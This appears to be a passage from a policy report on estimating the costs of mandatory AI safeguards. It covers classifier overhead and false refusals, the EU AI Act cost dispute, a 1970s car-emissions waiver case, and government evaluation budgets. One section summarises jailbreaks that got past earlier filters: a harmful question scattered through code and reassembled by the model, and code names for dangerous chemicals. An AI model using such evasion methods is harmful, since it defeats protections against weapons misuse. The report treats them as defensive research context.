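The cost of delay is easy to exaggerate. If a release slips by a month, most customers may buy a month later, and D should include only the profit that the firm never recovers. A firm that waits while its rivals sell will lose customers to them, but if the rule delays every firm equally, each loses less. A developer's estimate of its losses from acting alone is therefore too high for a rule that covers the whole market.

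False refusals are easy to leave out of the estimate because the developer receives no bill for them. *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004) distinguishes costs from expenditures. In its example, workers who must wear respirators bear a cost in discomfort that appears in no accounts unless higher wages compensate them for it. A user whose harmless question goes unanswered bears a similar cost. An official needs only the part of v that falls on the provider, such as cancelled subscriptions, to judge economic feasibility, but also needs the users' part to judge whether the rule is worth having.

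A provider that already owns enough chips may spend little extra to run a classifier on them. But if it is short of chips, the classifier takes capacity that the provider could have sold, and the true cost is the revenue it gives up.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The values for h and f in the example come from constitutional classifiers, filters that Anthropic puts on a model's inputs and outputs. The company writes rules describing permitted and forbidden content, has a language model generate examples of each, and trains the filters on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported an inference overhead of 23.7% and a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that a new version needed roughly 1% additional computing and had a refusal rate of 0.05%.

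| Yearly cost to the imaginary provider | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Inference overhead | $237 million | $10 million |
| False refusals | $38 million | $5 million |
| Training, engineering and delay | $30 million | $30 million |
| Total | $305 million | $45 million |

An official who used the overhead from the 2025 paper would overestimate this part of today's cost by a factor of more than twenty. The fall in overhead also makes it more useful to ask about training, engineering and delay, where published figures are scarcest. Together they make up two thirds of the total cost of the 2026 version, whereas computing makes up more than three quarters of the total for the 2025 version.

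Training and engineering cost about the same however many customers a firm has. A provider that spends $10 million a year on inference would pay about $100,000 for the new version's overhead. Training and engineering its own classifier would cost $20 million, twice its annual inference bill. Such a firm could afford to comply with the rule only if somebody sold or shared a finished classifier.

#### Why the computing fell

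*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks that got past the earlier kind of system. Some attackers scattered a harmful question across a long piece of computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others told the model to use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a filter that had not seen the question. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the question and the answer together. It let through fewer than half as many serious attacks per attempt, but needed 50% more computing than the previous generation.

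The researchers then screened conversations with a classifier that needs less computing and passed only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Finally, they replaced the screening classifier with a probe that reads the model's own activations. The probe needs almost no extra computing and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

The fall from 23.7% to 1% within a year came from a redesign, not a learning curve. At a 20% reduction per doubling of cumulative use, it would have taken about fourteen doublings, or nearly a 20,000-fold increase in use.

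An official can check the result without seeing Anthropic's accounts, much as EPA's engineers priced a car from its parts. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how much computing a probe adds with two of Google's open models, which have 27 billion and 4 billion parameters. If the smaller model processed every token the larger one did, it would add about 4/27, or 15%, to the computing. If it processed only 5.5% of the traffic, it would add about 0.8%. The probe itself would add less than a thousandth of 1%. This estimate ignores memory, idle chips and some other overheads, but it shows that a figure near 1% is plausible.

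The figure depends on the share of conversations that look suspicious. If 20% did, the overhead would be about 3%. That might happen at a company whose customers are mostly chemists, since the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A company that uses another firm's model through an interface can't run a probe, because it can't see the model's activations.

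#### How comparable the figures are

The 23.7% is extra computing relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 1% is relative to Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic charged five times as much. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a more expensive model. If computing costs differed as much as prices did, a classifier that adds 1% to Opus 4 would add about 5% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the imaginary provider would pay $50 million instead of $10 million.

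Another calculation gives a lower figure. Cunningham and colleagues found that the new system uses 3.5% as much computing as their version of the previous generation, and 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. Their version differs slightly from the 2025 system because one of its two filters was a smaller model. An official without better measurements could use a range of $8–50 million, which is far below $237 million. The saving is about 29-fold relative to the previous generation, rather than the widely quoted 40-fold, which is relative to an intermediate design that used more computing.

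Both overhead figures are also indirect. Sharma and colleagues estimated theirs by applying costs per token to a sample of real requests, and assumed that engineers had implemented the classifiers efficiently. A regulator could check such figures against the provider's computing records.

The refusal rates need even more care. The rise of 0.38 percentage points corresponds to 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it was not statistically significant. The figure also applies only to a filter for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same methods for a broader filter that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues later measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for their version of the previous generation of filter, which used a different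 threshold. In the example, these three rates would cost $38 million, $174 million and $7 million a year.

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the newer paper. The 0.05% figure is fairly reliable because Anthropic ran the classifiers on a month of real traffic without letting them block anything. That figure includes any requests the classifiers flagged correctly.

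The 2025 paper's figures for cost and protection come from different systems. Outsiders attacked a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused about 44% of traffic. The cheaper system, with the 23.7% overhead, had faced only automated tests. The 2026 paper reports both the refusal rate and 1,736 hours of red-teaming for the same system. The testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight test questions in enough detail.

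### Engineering time

Engineering makes up a third of the total in the 2026 version of the example, and estimates of engineering time are going out of date quickly. GitHub recently moved the software that runs its Copilot agents to another programming language, Rust. The rewrite took about three and a half months, and the new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. Toub (2026), who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

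GitHub promoted the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of AI agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the agents wrote most of the code for about $120,000, but that Toub's colleagues also built the connections to other software and reviewed the work. Toub's time, at $500,000 a year, would add about $140,000, and the colleagues' time would add more. The full cost was therefore at least twice the figure in the headlines, but probably still far below what a developer would have estimated in 2024.

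Officials should ask when a developer made its estimate and how much of the work it expected agents to do. But they should be wary of expecting a safeguard to be built as quickly as GitHub's rewrite. GitHub's team had a working program to copy, so it could test whether the new one behaved the same way. A new classifier has no such original, and no fixed set of tests can establish that attackers won't get past it. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team delivered the code in 128 batches with automated tests and human review. Jovanović adds that no human read all 800,000 lines, which a regulator might not accept for a safeguard against biological weapons.

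### The €31 billion estimate

Estimating the cost to a whole economy also requires deciding how many systems the rule covers. In July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, the industry-linked think tank that later criticised the Act's watermarking rules.

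The figures behind this estimate came from a study the Commission had requested. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that five proposed requirements would create, estimated the hours for each task, and added the cost of outside services and extra staff.

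| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues then reduced it by around 36% for 2025, because firms would do some of the work without a law and would get better at the rest. That leaves about €18,700, or 11% of the development cost. They assumed that the requirements would apply to the 10% of systems with the highest risks, and estimated that meeting them would cost the global industry €1.6–3.3 billion in 2025.

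CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, objected to Mueller's use of it. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) argues that Mueller probably multiplied the 17% by all AI investment, although the main requirements covered only high-risk systems, and ignored what firms already did. Correcting both points changes the total as follows.

| Share of AI that is high-risk | At the full 17% | After the 36% reduction |
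|---|---|---|
| 5% (the Commission's low figure) | €1.6 billion | €1.0 billion |
| 10% (Renda and colleagues) | €3.1 billion | €2.0 billion |
| 15% (the Commission's high figure) | €4.7 billion | €3.0 billion |
| 35% (Mueller's later argument) | €10.9 billion | €6.9 billion |
| 100% (the original estimate) | €31 billion | €19.8 billion |

The last column is slightly too low, because firms would have had less time to learn before 2025. Even so, CEPS was clearly right that €31 billion was far too high for the law as proposed.

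In reply, Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% share was arbitrary and that sectors making up 35% of the economy were exposed. The share was indeed an assumption, and the total depends on it more than on anything else in the calculation. But the 35% is too high, because the proposal covered particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not a program that plans the timetable.

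Mueller also asked why a law was necessary if firms already met part of it. The Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' goodwill. Mueller's question matters for a cost estimate because costs and benefits need the same baseline. If officials leave out the cost of tests that firms would run anyway, they can't count the accidents those tests prevent as a benefit of the law.

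The strongest criticism of the official figures is that they left out some costs. Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm without a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling its work, would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff excluded this because most companies making AI systems already had one. Even if that is true, a start-up without one would still have to pay for it. Mueller's figure of up to €400,000 for a small business appears to add the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, so it is a reasonable worst-case estimate but not a good guide to the average cost.

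The European Commission's own total was also surprisingly low. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives €100–500 million by 2025, plus a possible 2–5% of high-risk investment for verification. Renda and colleagues' range was at least three times higher, though part of the gap may be because their range covered the global industry. In an independent comparison, *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021), Haataja and Bryson found that the Commission had left some categories of cost out of its assessment. They also thought the Center for Data Innovation had missed the difference between the assessment and the study behind it. Both the Commission and the Center had used that study selectively, in ways that suited their own positions.

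The study probably understated the cost in the early years. Renda and colleagues excluded legal and consultancy fees, and called it "almost futile" to estimate one-off costs before anybody had defined the tests. These totals also exclude the obligations for general-purpose models that the AI Office now enforces, because the 2021 proposal had no separate duties for those models.

The €31 billion figure was still in use in March 2026, when *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) called for a delay to parts of the Act on behalf of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association. The figure appears only in the headline. The article itself estimates compliance costs at €3.3 billion a year, or about half the headline figure over five years.

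### Signs that an estimate is too high or too low

An estimate is probably inflated if it applies the cost of the strictest requirement to systems that the rule doesn't cover, as the €31 billion estimate did. Officials can find this error by asking for the number of systems and the cost per system separately.

Mixing yearly and one-off costs is another warning sign. Bonefeld-Dahl gives the initial cost for a firm of 50 people as up to €600,000, but the note supporting this figure lists €300,000 of annual operating costs. The article then adds a further cost of up to €150,000 a year, so it may count some costs twice.

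Developers can also overstate a rule's cost by counting work that serves other purposes too. Harrington and Morgenstern describe how analysts were still arguing in 2004 about how much the 1970 Clean Air Act had cost car makers. Electronic fuel injection, for example, reduced pollution, but it also saved fuel and might have spread through competition alone. If a developer already uses probes to find faults in its models, only the extra cost of using them as a safeguard belongs in the estimate.

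Underestimates tend to come from omissions. A category marked "not quantified" is counted as zero in the total, even though the true figure usually can't be zero. Officials should use a rough range instead and see whether the decision changes. They should also check that the estimate allows for updates like the one that increased the computing needed for Anthropic's classifiers by half.

An estimate for a narrow safeguard can be far too low for a broad one, as the refusal rates for the chemical weapons filter and its broader successor show. An average that is right for the industry can still be too low for small firms. Governments can also raise costs. In its 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the European Commission warned that late technical standards and delays in appointing authorities risked "significantly increasing the compliance costs". An estimate that assumes the standards and authorities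 will be in place on time omits these added costs.

Finally, officials should check who benefits from a low figure. Anthropic may gain from a rule that requires safeguards it already has, so a regulator should confirm the 1% on another company's model before applying it to the whole industry. Officials who want a rule also have a motive to accept a low estimate. As with test criteria, they should publish the formula and the list of cost categories before anyone fills in the numbers.

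## Deciding while the estimate is still uncertain

Officials may have a working prototype and a careful cost estimate and still not know whether developers can comply by the deadline. They must decide anyway, because postponing a requirement is also a decision. American officials faced this problem in 1972, when car makers asked for more time to meet new limits on exhaust emissions. The dispute led to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in which the judges weighed the harm of wrongly refusing the extra time against the harm of wrongly granting it.

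### The 1975 car standards

In 1970, Congress required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) than the law allowed for 1970 models. This was a technology-forcing rule, since nobody yet knew how manufacturers would comply. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) quotes the rule's main sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, as telling the Senate that industries would be "asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

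Congress also allowed the head of EPA to suspend the limits for one year if the suspension was essential to the public interest, the manufacturers had tried in good faith to meet them, the applicant had established that effective technology was not available in time, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences had not found otherwise. EPA had 60 days to answer an application.

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) applied in the spring of 1972. EPA collected results from 500 test cars, 116 of them run by companies that made emission controls. Only one car had met both limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles for which the law required cars to comply. The most promising device was the catalytic converter, an exhaust canister whose metal coating helps burn off pollutants. The Academy had reported in January that the necessary technology was "not available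 at this time". It added that the larger manufacturers might still succeed under conditions such as replacing the converter during the car's life and using petrol with very little lead.

William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, refused all five applications that May. His staff had measured emissions at 4,000 miles and multiplied them by a deterioration factor to predict emissions at 50,000 miles. For Ford they used a factor of about 0.8, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. The limit for hydrocarbons was 0.41 grams per mile, so a car that emitted 0.3 grams at 4,000 miles would pass under EPA's factor, at 0.24 grams, and fail under the Academy's, at 0.75.

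GM had done little testing of the best type of converter, so EPA took readings from GM cars without converters and assumed that a converter tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on them. EPA gave no margin of error for any of its predictions, although the Academy thought the manufacturers' data alone could be off by 20–30% in either direction.

### Which mistake would do more harm

All the applicants except Volvo went to court. George Allen, an EPA official, had already compared the two possible mistakes at the agency's hearings. He said that if EPA suspended the limits and the technology turned out to work, the agency probably couldn't reverse the suspension, because people would have relied on it. If EPA kept the limits and the technology failed, the agency could still relax them later.

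The judges thought that Allen had underestimated the harm from a late correction. They expected the government to relax the limits at the last minute to whatever level the slowest company could reach, rather than close an industry on which about one American job in seven depended. Ford, which seemed to be ahead, would by then have paid to build cleaner cars that were less pleasant to drive, and its rivals would be selling cheaper cars that performed better.

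On the other side, the Academy expected a one-year delay to affect total emissions only slightly, because 1974 model-year cars already emitted 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. The judges added that strict limits could even raise emissions for a while if higher prices and worse performance led people to keep their old cars. They concluded that wrongly refusing the suspension was riskier than wrongly granting it.

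This conclusion affected what each side had to prove. The manufacturers held the test data, so they had to show that the technology was more likely than not unavailable, and they had done so with the only real measurements anybody had. EPA could answer with a prediction, but it had to show that its method of predicting was reliable, and the judges had "grave doubts" that it was. The judges rejected GM's argument that "available" meant available on the day of the application, because engineers could keep improving the converters for much of the two years before production. But they distinguished prediction from "prophecy", and in February 1973 they gave EPA 60 days to decide again.

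### A phased start in California

By then the evidence was much better. Six GM cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three still met the limits. EPA published a new prediction method, discussed it with the companies' engineers and dropped several features they had disputed. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reproduces the result. Ruckelshaus expected, with 95% confidence, that GM could certify models making up at least 93% of its sales. The figure was 55% for Ford, 26% for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. For the whole industry it was 66%, which he thought too low to meet demand.

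Ruckelshaus was also worried about mass production. Ten million cars would need a part that nobody had made in such numbers, and the companies had skipped the usual trial period. He wrote that he might have discounted a warning about this if it had come only from the car makers. But two suppliers of converter parts agreed with them, even though a delay would reduce their sales.

On 11 April he suspended the limits for a year and set interim standards.

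| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim limits for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, and its limits were strict enough to require a converter on every car sold there. Most models could meet the limits in other states without one. Ruckelshaus's plan would therefore give every company experience with converters on a small scale. He had also considered a single national limit, but it would have forced the least advanced companies to fit converters to most of their cars while the most advanced fitted hardly any.

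All sides promptly condemned the compromise, according to *The auto pollution muddle* (White, 1973). *Time* reported that GM's chairman was "dismayed" that even the interim limits were so strict. But GM fitted converters to all its 1975 cars, Chrysler to 75% and Ford to 70%, according to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979). The converters added about $110 to the price of a car.

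The original limits took much longer. Congress postponed them in 1974 and 1977, and EPA postponed them in 1975 because it feared that converters would emit dangerous amounts of sulphates, which Dexter says never happened. The hydrocarbon limit first applied to 1980 models, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit came later still.

It therefore remains uncertain whether the industry could have met the original limits in 1975. Converters did succeed, but under looser limits. In 1976 California tested four Volvos with an improved converter, and on average they met the original limits and even the stricter nitrogen oxide limit that American manufacturers were calling impossible. But these Volvos had four-cylinder engines with fuel injection, while most American cars had larger engines and carburettors.

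### A threshold for deciding

The judges' comparison of the two mistakes can be turned into a rule. Let L1 be the loss from imposing a requirement that proves infeasible, L2 the loss from waiving one that was feasible, and p the probability that it is feasible. Imposing the requirement then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L1, and waiving it has an expected loss of p × L2. Imposing is better when

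p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require a new safeguard for AI models. If it requires the safeguard and the safeguard proves infeasible, developers will waste money and withdraw useful products, at a loss of $300 million. If it waives a feasible safeguard, the public will suffer $100 million of avoidable harm, after subtracting what the safeguard would have cost. The government should therefore require the safeguard only if the chance that it is feasible exceeds 300/400, or 75%. Officials who put that chance at 60% should waive the safeguard, even though it will probably work.

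If the government can grant a waiver to any developer that tries and fails, and this cuts L1 to $50 million, the threshold falls to 50/150, or 33%. The same officials should then impose the safeguard, even though their opinion of the technology hasn't changed, because a mistake would cost less. The D.C. Circuit made a similar point in 1973 when it called the suspension a "safety valve" that allowed the government to be firmer about the rule itself.

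Under the formula, a threshold of 75% means that a developer should get relief if it shows a 26% chance that it cannot comply. The judges held the car makers to a higher standard of proof, "more likely than not", which is right only when the two losses are equal. They allowed for one loss being greater by making EPA defend its method.

### Making a mistake cheaper

The table compares five policies for the same safeguard when it has a 60% chance of being feasible, with values in millions of dollars. It assumes developers can certainly meet the interim standard, which provides half the benefit.

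| Policy | Loss if feasible | Loss if infeasible | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose with no way out | 0 | 300 | 120 |
| Waive entirely | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Impose, with waivers | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Set an interim standard | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Impose on a tenth of the market | 90 | 30 | 66 |

**Waivers** work best here, but only if officials grant them before developers have spent the money. If developers have already lost $200 million by then, the threshold is still 67%. Car makers began tooling up about two years before production, so a waiver in the last few months would have saved them little. For AI, the right date depends on the safeguard. Anthropic put a new classifier into service within nineteen days, so officials could decide on a waiver for a classifier fairly close to the deadline. They would have to decide on a waiver for filtering training data before the developer starts training.

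**Interim standards** reduce the loss from waiting. Ruckelshaus's national limits achieved a little over half of the improvement between the 1974 limits and the original 1975 limits. A 1975 article in the Congressional Record credited converters with 83% of the final goal, apparently because it counted from uncontrolled cars. The smaller figure is the right one for this decision because the 1974 limits already existed.

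**Phasing** looks like a poor choice in the table because, if losses are proportional to market share, a mixture of two policies can never beat the better one. Phasing is worthwhile when a failure in a small part of the market does much less than a proportional share of the damage, or when lessons from the first phase improve the second. Ruckelshaus expected that a faulty batch of converters for California would not stop the whole industry, and that the companies would have a few months of experience before certifying their 1976 models.

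A government could not phase in a misuse safeguard state by state in this way, because attackers would use the unprotected service. It could start with the most dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, and add others later. The EU's marking code phases in requirements by function, with a later date for detection tools that work across providers.

**Scheduled reviews** are valuable because evidence can improve quickly. Between the two car decisions, GM went from having hardly tested the best converter to leading the industry. In the example, officials who had to either impose the requirement outright or waive it entirely would lose $60 million on average, so a test that settled the question in time would be worth up to that amount. Waiver applications can also produce evidence. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* examines how EPA's suspension hearings helped it learn what the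 technology could do. EPA also used the hearings to subpoena data from companies that had not applied.

Performance standards make success more likely by leaving the method open. If each method independently has a 50% chance of working by the deadline, the chance that at least one works is 75% with two methods and 87.5% with three. Real methods often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller. A method also has to be ready in time. Honda had an engine that easily met the 1975 emissions limits without a catalytic converter, but other companies would have needed well over five years to adapt their factories to it.

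*Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) studied patents on car emission controls under rules of this kind from 1970 to 1998. It found that both car makers and their suppliers introduced more advanced controls, so an open standard can also encourage innovation at companies that the rule doesn't bind.

### Objections to the rule

Nobody can measure the losses L1 and L2 precisely, but the threshold depends only on their ratio. If officials can agree that wrongly imposing a safeguard would be between one and three times as bad as wrongly waiving it, the threshold lies between 50% and 75%. A safeguard with an 85% chance of being feasible passes anywhere in that range. If the chance is 60%, the result depends on where in the range the threshold falls, so it's worth refining the estimate of the losses.

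Officials can more easily overlook part of a loss than measure it badly. In 1973 everybody discussed the loss from a one-year delay, and the judges stressed that their ruling did not support further delays. But the hydrocarbon limit came five years late. If a waiver in the example led to five years of delay at $100 million a year, L2 would be $500 million and the threshold would fall from 75% to 37.5%. No official could have foreseen every cause of delay, but an industry that has won one postponement has an obvious reason to ask for another. Even the first year of delay may have done more harm than "modest" suggests. EPA's staff expected no measurable effect on carbon monoxide in 7 of the 25 regions with the worst problems, which implies that they expected one in the other 18.

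The calculation is harder to rely on when the harm is very severe. Suppose a safeguard could prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion, and L1 is still $300 million.

| Reduction in the chance of disaster | L2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $10 million | 97% |
| 0.1 percentage points | $100 million | 75% |
| 1 percentage point | $1 billion | 23% |

Officials cannot determine from today's evidence which row is right for a safeguard against AI-assisted weapons. The formula is still somewhat useful because it shows that the disagreement is about the size of the danger, not the technology. But officials should not present a threshold calculated from such numbers as a finding. They should also consider restricting the dangerous ability until a safeguard exists, an option the formula leaves out. With cars, this would have meant shutting down the industry, but with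 an AI model it might mean limiting detailed help with virology to verified researchers, which would be much less disruptive.

Waivers can also discourage effort. If developers expect to get one, they may try less hard, and the probability of success could fall from 60% to 30%. That is below the 33% threshold, so the waiver would have removed the case for the safeguard it was meant to support. Congress tried to prevent this by requiring applicants to act in good faith, but Chrysler's application showed how hard that condition is to enforce. Chrysler had spent about a third as much on emission control per dollar of sales as Ford and GM had. It had also passed over the supplier with the best test results, largely to save about $5 a car. Ruckelshaus still accepted its good faith "with serious reservations", mainly because a refusal could have closed the company.

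A penalty that officials are afraid to use deters little, so a smaller one may work better. Since 1977, American law has let manufacturers keep selling heavy truck engines that miss certain standards if they pay a penalty on each engine. EPA sets the penalty high enough to protect competitors that comply. A developer with a waiver could similarly pay a fee based on what the waiver saves it. Gerard and Lave (2007) argue more generally in *Experiments in technology forcing* that how a government implements such a rule strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads.

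A fee would also help companies that invested early, which otherwise lose out when a deadline is postponed. The judges worried that a delay would hurt Ford in this way, though by April 1973 GM was ahead. GM had reportedly spent about $215 million on converters, and it told Congress they were ready while Ford and Chrysler were asking for a freeze at the 1974 limits. Officials should expect early investors to oppose a delay. An AI developer whose strict filter annoys its customers is in a similar position if its rivals get another year without one.

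A government can avoid most of these problems by waiting until a safeguard has succeeded elsewhere. The National Research Council notes that European governments did this with cars, requiring new controls only after they had worked in the American market. Waiting avoids the excessive optimism Congress had about train control and cellulosic biofuel, but it works only if another government acts first.

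### What a published decision should contain

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result in 1973 but not with his colleagues' reasoning. He wrote that he did not know enough about "deterioration factor adjustments" and the like to judge EPA's statistics. He wanted the agency to let informed opponents attack its method before it decided, so that judges would not have to assess the engineering themselves. A published decision allows the same kind of criticism later, if it contains enough detail:

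- the full specification of the requirement
- the probability that the firms it covers can comply, with a range, and separate figures for firms that differ
- both losses, with ranges, and the threshold that follows from them
- the data the officials left out or adjusted, with their reasons
- the best evidence against the decision, and their answer to it
- the conditions for a waiver, when it expires, and what the developer must do in the meantime
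- the date of the next review, and the results that would change the decision

Ruckelshaus's second decision meets much of this standard. He gave a figure for each company, explained how his staff had chosen and adjusted the data, discussed the Academy's latest report, and recorded his doubts about Chrysler. But he wrote that the production risks "cannot be quantified" and gave no probability for them, so nobody can now work out how likely a stoppage had to be for his decision to make sense.

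His figures for the companies were also cautious, because each was a minimum he was 95% sure of. An official who puts such a minimum into the formula allows for the same risk twice, since the threshold already reflects that one mistake is more harmful than the other. The decision should give the most likely figure and show the uncertainty separately.

An agency needs a series of outcomes to judge whether its 60% estimates are good. If it gives twenty requirements a 60% chance of being feasible, about twelve should turn out to be feasible. The agency can find this out only if it also follows up the requirements it waived, because companies have little reason to demonstrate that they could have complied. In the car dispute, the evidence came from Volvo, which was trying to protect its American sales. An agency could check this itself by testing the best available safeguard on the date the waived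 requirement would have taken effect.

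## The staff, computing power and independence the work requires

Building safeguards, estimating their cost and following up earlier decisions take specialists, and the US government employs few of them for its size. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, raised its 2026 budget to about $15 million. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, counts the loan and puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves the loan out and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's.

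The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 200 staff, according to *Director AISI*, its job advert from June 2026. More than 100 of them are technical, according to the accounts of DSIT (2026), its parent department at the time. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, which would mean CAISSI has fewer than 70.

The British lead may grow. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised AISI another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Over four years, that would be £30 million a year, about four times CAISSI's regular budget. The US administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISSI in 2027, mostly to test new models faster. One bill would allow it $20 million, and the draft of another $100 million. But CAISSI's parent, NIST, is shrinking. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported in early 2026 that NIST had lost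 more than 700 positions since the administration took office. NIST's figures show its laboratory funding falling from $843.9 million in 2026 to $729.2 million under the 2027 request, so NIST will probably have fewer measurement specialists to lend to CAISSI.

Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISSI found. This gap is consistent with the difference in their resources, but the documents aren't a fair measure of CAISSI's work, because companies would not publish what it found in classified tests.

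### What a larger American centre would cost

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives CAISI and estimated the staff and money each would take. A "limited" centre that runs basic evaluations and writes baseline standards would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" centre that does all the tasks would cost $84 million a year.

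| Part of the $84 million | Cost |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing technical experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | About $32 million |

IFP spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at bodies such as AISI. Its $84 million figure is therefore closer to a typical budget for such a body than to an independent estimate of what the country needs. IFP also expects an evaluation to last many years before it needs a major update. That may be true of a test of biological knowledge, but it is optimistic for a test of safeguards, because attackers change their methods.

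IFP did not estimate the cost of checking developers' claims that a safeguard is infeasible. Some of the work it priced overlaps with this, especially the work on resistance to attack, but most of the cost of a team to judge such claims would come on top of these budgets.

### A budget for twenty people

The division of jobs below is illustrative. It covers the work from the first specification to the published decision.

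| Job | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineers | 6 | Build safeguards and train models to test them on |
| Red-teamers | 4 | Attack the team's own safeguards and the developers' |
| Statisticians | 3 | Set thresholds and sample sizes, and check extrapolations |
| Cost analysts | 3 | Price safeguards and examine developers' records |
| Lawyer | 1 | Fit the specification to the statute and draft requests for evidence |
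| Security officer | 1 | Protect model weights and trade secrets |
| Manager and editor | 2 | Plan the work and publish it |

IFP estimates a cost of about $350,000 a person. It assumes a salary of $195,200 and multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other expenses.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 × $350,000 | $7.00 million |
| Other overhead | 10% of staff costs | $0.70 million |
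| Outside contracts | 10% of staff and overhead | $0.77 million |
| Computing | 8% of staff and overhead | $0.62 million |
| Total | | $9.09 million |

This team would use nearly all of CAISSI's regular budget. If each claim takes four specialists six months, its sixteen engineers, red-teamers, statisticians and analysts could assess eight claims a year, at about $1.1 million each. That is cheap if a wrong decision could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

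Computing is the budget item most likely to be too low. The $0.62 million would cover the training runs for *Deep Ignorance*, which cost $476,000, and leave about $140,000 for everything else that year. The full $0.62 million is about $128 per person per working day. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a team of 20 would spend its computing money in 13 days and would need $11.5 million for 240 working days, which is more than its whole budget.

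A government team doesn't have to match this. OpenAI pays less to use its models than its customers do, and some of its heavy use may not be worthwhile. But even at a quarter of OpenAI's rate, the team would spend $2.9 million a year on AI agents. Adding $1 million for two training projects the size of *Deep Ignorance* would bring the total budget to about $12.3 million. Matching OpenAI's rate in full would raise the total to about $21 million.

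Any such figure soon goes out of date. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the recent growth in agent use by the company's researchers, valued at list prices. If that use kept doubling every month, $2,400 a day would become $19,200 in three months. Growth that fast can't last long, but governments normally set budgets a year or more ahead. IFP notes that the administration prepared its 2027 request for CAISSI before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A feasibility team therefore needs a reserve it can spend on computing without waiting for the next budget.

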